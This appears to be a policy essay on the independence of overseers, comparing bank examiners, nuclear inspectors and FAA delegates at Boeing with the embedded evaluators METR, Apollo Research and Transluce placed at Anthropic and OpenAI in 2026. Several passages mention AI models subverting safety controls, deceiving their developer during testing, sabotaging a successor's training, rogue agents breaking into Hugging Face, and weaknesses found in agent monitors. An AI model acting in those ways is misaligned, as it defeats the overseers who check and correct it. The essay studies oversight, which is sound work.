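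In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), his report found that examiners lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, even though some worked in the banks' own offices. Examiners were demoralised when a bank complained about them and their bosses didn't back them up. A later summary by the Federal Reserve adds that supervisors deferred to banks most when profits were high, and that habitually seeking consensus delayed them. The Fed circulated the report mainly among its own staff and never formally completed it.

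The banks did not choose these examiners or pay their salaries, so an overseer can become deferential even without the conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. But Beim's report relied on interviews and did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones. The same Fed document describes a 2011 review by the Fed's inspector general of 35 failed banks, most of them small. There too, many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late. Small banks don't normally have resident examiners, so working inside the bank is probably not the main cause of deference.

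The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570* took up "troubling reports" from former employees about the New York Fed's examination teams. The best-known, Carmen Segarra, had worked inside Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded meetings. She concluded that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change her mind before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her because of her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

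### Thirty-one open warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Fed's review doesn't mention examiners being based at the bank, so the case is better evidence about access than about working on site. The examiners had plenty of access and had noticed many problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2023).

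SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It depended on large deposits from technology companies, mostly above the government insurance limit, and stood to lose heavily if interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners identified deficiencies in how SVB managed its interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They also planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they finished.

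The Fed gave several reasons for the delay. Supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking agreement. SVB had earned good ratings as a smaller bank, which made it harder for a new team to treat it as badly run. Since 2019, Fed policy had also emphasised reducing the burden on banks and required more proof from supervisors.

The Fed was judging itself, but the staff who wrote the review had not supervised SVB and could read internal messages, according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023). They finished in under seven weeks. In 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed official in charge of supervision, commissioned another review from Starling, a consulting firm. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling found supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. Examiners thought doing nothing was safer for them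 personally than acting and being wrong.

Starling also concluded that the loosening of bank rules after 2018 had not caused the delay, which contradicts the 2023 review. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's independence. They wrote that the firm appeared to have deep ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed the looser rules, and that Bowman had voted for those rules. The Fed has not released the full report. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so it may contain little new evidence.

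Both reviews concluded that supervisors had seen signs of trouble but did not make the bank respond in time. That finding is fairly credible because the reviewers had different political reasons to find fault. But neither review is independent enough to settle how much the looser rules mattered.

Starling's second interim review is harder to reconcile with its first. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, the second review found that supervisors had taken substantial action, but that it failed because the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks shared responsibility. Perhaps supervisors wrote many warnings but rarely insisted that the bank fix the problems.

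SVB's supervisors may also have focused on the wrong things. According to testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), they were "plenty assertive", but about compliance procedures rather than the risks that sank the bank. An examiner paid a bounty for each finding would have been paid well for 31 warnings. In a July 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman similarly said that "more findings do not equal better supervision."

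The Fed is now reviewing its outstanding warnings and plans to turn the less important ones into nonbinding observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). This could help examiners concentrate on serious risks, but it could also let banks escape warnings they dislike. Someone has to decide which risks are serious, and SVB's supervisors got that decision wrong.

Shared decisions can make silence attractive to an examiner. Suppose she thinks a weakness has a 10% chance of destroying a bank. If she raises the alarm and the bank survives, the quarrel does her 1 unit of harm. If she says nothing and the bank fails, the damage to her career is 20 units. Her expected harm is 0.9 units if she speaks up and 2 if she stays silent, so she speaks up. But if a committee of ten shares the blame equally, her expected harm from silence falls to 0.2 units, and she stays silent.

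The Fed's reforms try to make individuals responsible. Examination teams must now send the head office monthly reports on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, which makes it harder for a committee to overlook their doubts. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) describes a plan for five regions, each under one leader. However, Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%.

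### What happened when the examiners left

A lot can go wrong when there are too few examiners. In the 1980s, the government moved a regional supervisor of savings and loans, banks that mostly made home loans, from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left rather than move. The two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

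*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that these institutions responded by making riskier loans, growing faster and relying more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions.

The staff left because of the move, not because of anything the institutions had done, so this is much better evidence than a comparison of banks that regulators had chosen to watch more or less closely. The regional economy is also an unlikely explanation, because *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018 draft) found no such pattern at otherwise similar institutions with a different supervisor. In 1986 the government sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks, and an earlier version of the paper (2017) reports that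 the extra risk-taking then stopped.

More supervision also seems to help at banks that already have some. The largest banks in each Fed district get extra attention from supervisors, and *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares them with similar banks that don't get it. The closely watched banks had safer loans and more stable results, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

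These studies measure how much supervision banks received, so they can't show whether examiners work better when based inside the bank. But they suggest that even examiners with the faults Beim described are worth having.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plants have normally had at least two inspectors. They can go almost anywhere on the site without notice, watch the control room, attend the daily meetings and read the plant's internal fault reports. In an emergency, they can tell the NRC what is happening within minutes.

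The NRC has several ways to keep inspectors independent. It pays them, forbids them to own shares in nuclear companies and has traditionally moved them to another site after at most seven years. Resident inspectors report to a regional office, which also sends specialists to inspect particular systems. The NRC itself can fine the owner or order the plant to shut down.

After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies founded their own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they realised that an accident at one plant could close all of them. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other plants visits each site and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, who dislike coming last in front of their peers.

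The grades also affect what plants pay for insurance. American nuclear companies insure much of their property through a mutual insurer that they own together, and it charges more for plants with poor grades. A bad grade therefore costs a plant's owner money even without an accident. The other owners have a financial reason to want honest grades because they share the cost of a disaster.

INPO's closeness to the industry has advantages. An engineer from another plant can recognise a bad habit that a government inspector might miss, and staff may speak more freely if their words won't appear in a newspaper or lead to a fine. But a company can ignore private criticism. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had much more influence after the shutdown,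 when it sent the owner's directors a scathing letter and the company's top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to less than one by the 2000s. Resident inspectors and INPO probably both contributed, but it is impossible to say how much each did, because every plant had both, and training and equipment improved over the same period.

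### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick remained, and engineers had never designed it to hold back the reactor's pressure.

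Congress's investigators, the General Accounting Office, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have prevented the damage. Working at the plant had given NRC inspectors the evidence they needed, but they did not recognise the importance of the signs of leaks and corrosion or fully pass the information on. They seem to have failed more because they lacked expertise and communicated poorly than because they were friendly with the plant's staff. The owner had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and the NRC later fined the owner $5.45 million.

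Deference was more obvious at headquarters. In 2001, cracks at other plants led the NRC to ask for inspections by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its next refuelling, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that they had done so largely to spare the owner money. These officials did not work at the plant, which again suggests that an overseer can defer to a company without working inside it.

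INPO also failed at Davis-Besse. Its teams visited while the acid was eating into the lid, but neither their grades nor their effect on insurance premiums got the owner to clean and inspect the lid properly. An insurance discount based on grades can reward only the safety that graders notice. INPO also kept its grades secret, so outsiders could not question whether Davis-Besse deserved its grade.

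### Boeing employees who certify Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' employees to check aircraft for it since well before the jet age. A Boeing engineer might review a wing test and certify to the FAA that the wing meets the rules. She knows the aircraft far better than most government inspectors could, and can approve a change the day her colleagues finish it. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

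The FAA once appointed the Boeing engineers who acted on its behalf, and they dealt directly with its staff. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees acted for the FAA, while the FAA office overseeing them had only a few dozen staff.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because it relied on a single sensor that was faulty. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development without making sure that everyone at the FAA who needed to understand the change did.

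The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had kept important information from the agency. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the FAA.

The committee also published the results of Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The results don't show how often pressure changed a decision. Government staff could be deferential too. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

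Congress changed the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf and assign them advisers from its own staff, and the law forbids the company to interfere with their work. Boeing also reorganised how these employees are managed. But in 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing could still retaliate against them, particularly through their salaries and layoff rankings.

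In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. According to the agency, one Boeing employee had pressed another, who acted for the FAA, to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards so that the company could deliver it on time. The second employee refused. The protections may have helped, but blocking the approval still depended on her willingness to resist the pressure.

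Boeing still inspects some of its own work, under authority that the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. This gives the FAA a regular sample of its own inspections to compare with Boeing's, much like the backchecks in Gujarat, provided that it inspects aircraft in its own weeks as carefully as it would if nobody else were checking.

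### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The case for having someone other than the company employ the overseer is strong. Boeing could threaten an engineer's salary, while Goldman Sachs could only complain to an examiner's boss. Outside pay removes the simplest way for a company to punish honesty, though the Beim report shows that it doesn't prevent deference.

The hope of a future job in the industry could also tempt an examiner to be lenient. American law therefore bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave government. The ban is sensible and has few drawbacks, but there is less evidence that job prospects make examiners lenient. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues looked for this effect among American bank examiners in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) and found no support for it.

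The same study provides some of the best evidence for rotating overseers. State and federal examiners take turns at many American banks on a schedule set by law, so neither chooses when to visit. Federal examiners lowered ratings nearly twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient.

Rotating inspections between two agencies probably protects independence more than rotating individual inspectors within one. As with factory auditors, a newcomer from the same office may notice more, but she inherits her predecessor's files, bosses and assumptions. SVB got a new supervisory team in 2021, but the bank's old ratings still shaped the team's view of it.

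A second reviewer also has to look at the evidence herself. If two reviewers each have a 60% chance of recognising a problem and work separately, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. If the second reads only the first one's summary, that chance stays close to 60%. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors' incomplete reports made it hard for their superiors to correct their mistakes.

**Legal powers.** An inspector's power to compel access and repairs matters most when a company won't cooperate. INPO could not reform Peach Bottom until the NRC had shut it down. But the Fed had ample powers over SVB and used them too slowly, and the NRC drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse without issuing it. Powers are therefore more useful if they take effect automatically after a deadline. For example, if a bank has not fixed a serious weakness within six months, the rules could stop it from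 growing until it does. The restriction would apply without supervisors having to agree on it, though they could agree to waive it.

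## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

The embedded evaluators who began work at Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 are there because the companies agreed to let them in. Unlike a bank, which can't turn an examiner away, an AI company can refuse an evaluator or decline to renew her contract. The evaluators' independence therefore depends largely on the terms they negotiated.

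Those terms are better than the ones evaluators accepted a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

### From promises to contracts

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In the proposal, which Gyges quotes, Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and committed Anthropic to start without waiting for its rivals. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at OpenAI.

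Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by Anthropic's account, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker promise, since a company could arguably keep it by hiring one firm to test a finished model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presents its later agreements as honouring the Accord and doesn't mention Altman's promise. He thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept the Accord but not Altman's promise.

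Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space, internal tools and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

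Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
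- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers fix problems.

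### Who controls what

The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms come from Anthropic's announcement and from what Apollo Research and Transluce have published about their own agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert safety controls | OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation |
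| What the company can remove from reports | Material in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Any non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

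METR and Transluce take no money from the companies for this work, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides it with equipment and workspace. Goodfire has a more obvious commercial interest. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If a sale is still possible, a harsh assessment could cost Goodfire far more than a fee. But Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, much as a penetration tester helps a client, so its independence matters less to the public than METR's.

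OpenAI chose the training run that METR is examining, and METR sets its own priorities within it. The largest run is a sensible choice, but METR won't find a problem that arose only in another one. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful protection because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, even if nobody can overrule a refusal. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

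**Redaction and delay.** Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication as well as to redact. The tightest restriction is the ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal models. As Apollo Research warned, a model can do damage inside the company before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Under the ban, Transluce couldn't tell the public if it found that an internal model had deceived OpenAI during testing.

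Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. Someone other than management will therefore know if the public version leaves out something serious. The arrangement would be stronger if the committee had to say publicly whether it agreed with the redactions.

**Ending the arrangement.** If OpenAI dislikes an assessor, it can let a short contract run out rather than expel the assessor. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the broader assessment.

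### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had spent more than two months inside Anthropic when the company announced the October arrangement. On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

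METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

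Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment led many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He says one of the assessment's central conclusions was that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

Readers had to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said so at the start of the assessment. It also listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic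 wanted to keep secret.

Anthropic's explanation is believable. Details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors, and Amodei had been urging the industry to slow down. The published conclusion was also unwelcome enough to suggest that Anthropic was not using redactions to protect its image. But a company with the right to remove anything non-public could hide an embarrassing detail as easily as a dangerous one, and only METR and Anthropic know what is missing. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

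The categories Anthropic announced in October are much narrower than "any non-public information". The November assessment may have followed older terms because the work began in August. If METR's next reports leave out as much evidence as the November assessment did, the narrower categories will have made little difference.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had substantially sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration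 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but the two descriptions leave quite different impressions. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic had ruled out something it privately considered plausible. Only someone with access to the private version could have pointed this out, which is a good argument for embedded evaluation even when the evaluator can't publish most of her evidence.

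Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had thought it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the early warning threshold, so Anthropic moved closer to METR's view but didn't fully adopt it. METR may have prompted the change, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and misleading investors can be illegal. The filing therefore can't show how much an evaluator influences a company that has no such reason to be careful.

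### METR's money, friends and authority

Donors pay for METR's work and, according to its *Updates*, committed about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. Its investigations are small by comparison. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and also found several.

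The Anthropic assessment was larger, but it still took only about half a person-year (2.5 people for 11 weeks). At an assumed $500,000 a year per researcher in salary and overheads, it would have cost about $265,000, less than 0.5% of the money METR had just raised. METR can therefore easily afford to work without fees, but it can't buy access.

Gyges argues that METR still isn't financially independent because it accepts free tokens from developers, though it refuses their cash. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The tokens that METR spends on examining Anthropic are a cost of the examination, like the desk and the laptop, but free tokens for its other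 research are a benefit that it could lose. METR has the money to pay for them, and doing so could remove this doubt.

Gyges's concerns about donors are harder to assess. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR appears to have mostly stopped taking money directly from Coefficient Giving, but Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving funds. He suspects that everyone understood where the money would go, but admits he can't prove it.

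If the grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of the total. Losing it would hurt METR but not force it to close. The donors have less to give away if Anthropic's value falls, but they support this work because they worry about AI, so a report that hid a serious danger would defeat their purpose.

METR's social ties are a better reason for concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from examining Anthropic. Those rules exist because an auditor may soften a finding about a friend without meaning to. METR could assign staff who have no close ties to the company they examine, though in such a small field that may exclude some of the best people.

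Gyges also considers METR far too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. This is only partly right, because small METR teams have found vulnerabilities and misleading claims that the companies had missed or left uncorrected. But a team of six can't watch everything that thousands of employees do, so it depends on sampling records well and on staff who tell it where to look.

His last objection is that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, so he thinks Amodei's comparison of METR to a bank regulator is badly misleading. METR itself said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. It has since gained far more access, but no more legal power. The comparison accurately describes where METR's staff sit and what they can read, but it is wrong about what happens if the company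 refuses to cooperate.

### What evaluators had asked for

On September 18, between the chief executives' promises and the first contracts, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, who signed in a personal capacity. They asked for five things:

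1. Evaluators should be independent. They should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on their findings.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. Redactions should go through a time-limited process and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
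4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI does well on the second condition, with four organisations working on different problems. It falls short on the fifth, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Anthropic gives METR access much closer to an employee's, but its redactions in November were hard to reconcile with the third condition. They may have protected real trade secrets, which the letter permits, but the company had the right to redact much more than that.

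The letter cites AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of terms the industry could adopt more widely. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it, and Transluce will follow it when documenting the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A common format will let readers see which companies offered evaluators worse terms, though it won't improve those terms by itself.

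Apollo Research also got less access than it had called for. In September it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes rules that limit its access at OpenAI to what the assessment covers. Apollo did keep the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential.

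Apollo and Transluce may have been right to accept less than they had asked for. If they had refused, OpenAI could have chosen less demanding evaluators or none at all. But OpenAI has now learned that they will accept less, so it has little reason to offer more next time unless they are prepared to leave or the public notices the shortfall.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

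Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company's monitor missed a third of its AI agents for forty days. Apollo can publish this if it has access to the logs needed to verify it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

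OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said they have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but insists that this isn't what Altman promised.

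OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in security, because every outsider with access gives thieves another possible way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. This risk is a good reason to make evaluators use company laptops on company premises, as both developers do, but a weaker reason to control which employees they talk to.

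### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October, shortly before these agreements. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

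Korbak was METR's technical contact while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

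In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to do what had been a normal part of the job, such as consulting independent safety organisations. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can lead to sudden dismissal, nobody at OpenAI knows what is allowed.

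OpenAI denied in an internal memo and a public statement that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work required a high degree of trust (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not publicly said what information the three mishandled.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

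Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have shared only what outside experts needed, but through channels that prevented OpenAI from verifying this. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to dislike disappearing messages. But without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was reasonable, or whether OpenAI would have been more lenient about the same conduct if the conversation had been less critical.

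Dismissals like these could make evaluators less likely to hear about problems, whoever was right. In the earlier example, each of twenty engineers had a 5% chance of reporting a gap, so the chance of at least one report was 64%. If the dismissals made each engineer half as likely to report the gap to an evaluator, her chance of hearing about it would fall to 40%.

OpenAI's list of pre-approved staff could reduce this fear, because an engineer on the list knows she is allowed to talk. The dismissed researchers had asked for clear procedures. But the company writes the list, and the person with the most worrying information may not be on it.

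### What bad news costs an evaluator

METR has not yet lost its access for publishing bad news. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk. Later that year, Anthropic gave METR's staff much wider access. METR published its account of the Hugging Face break-in in August and its findings about OpenAI's weak monitoring on October 22. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR.

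This record is encouraging, but the circumstances were unusual. A series of incidents with rogue agents had alarmed the public, and a developer that expelled a critical evaluator in the autumn of 2026 would have looked as if it had something to hide. An evaluator whose six-week contract quietly lapses in a calmer year may have less protection. Companies also choose whom to invite, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell if a company had passed over an organisation because of its past criticism.

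METR also benefits from finding problems, since donors and journalists are more likely to notice an evaluator that does. Bova and colleagues warned about this implicit bounty, which could tempt an evaluator to exaggerate. METR's November work shows little sign of exaggeration. METR gave wide ranges for its estimates and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low.

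METR is well known and has tens of millions of dollars and agreements with two rival developers, so it could survive losing one of those agreements. A smaller organisation with a single contract would have much more to lose by reporting honestly. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing to longer contracts that they can end only for a stated cause, such as a security breach, and by letting someone other than management decide whether the cause is genuine.

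Employees have so far suffered most from contact with evaluators, if Korbak's account of his dismissal is right. In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but makes no similar request for the staff who talk to them. Future agreements could include a promise that nobody will suffer for answering an evaluator's questions truthfully through an approved channel.

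## Which incentives would proposed laws and insurance schemes create?

A law could give evaluators powers that they can't get by negotiating with AI companies, such as a right to see internal records without the company's consent. But several of the 2026 laws and bills would still let a company choose and pay its own auditor. Frontier developers can also choose and pay their own auditors under the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

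### Private regulators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the "regulatory markets" that Bova and colleagues modelled. Developers would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, and the government would decide which safety outcomes those regulators must secure. According to AI Frontiers, the reasoning is that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. Private regulators would be closer to the work, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

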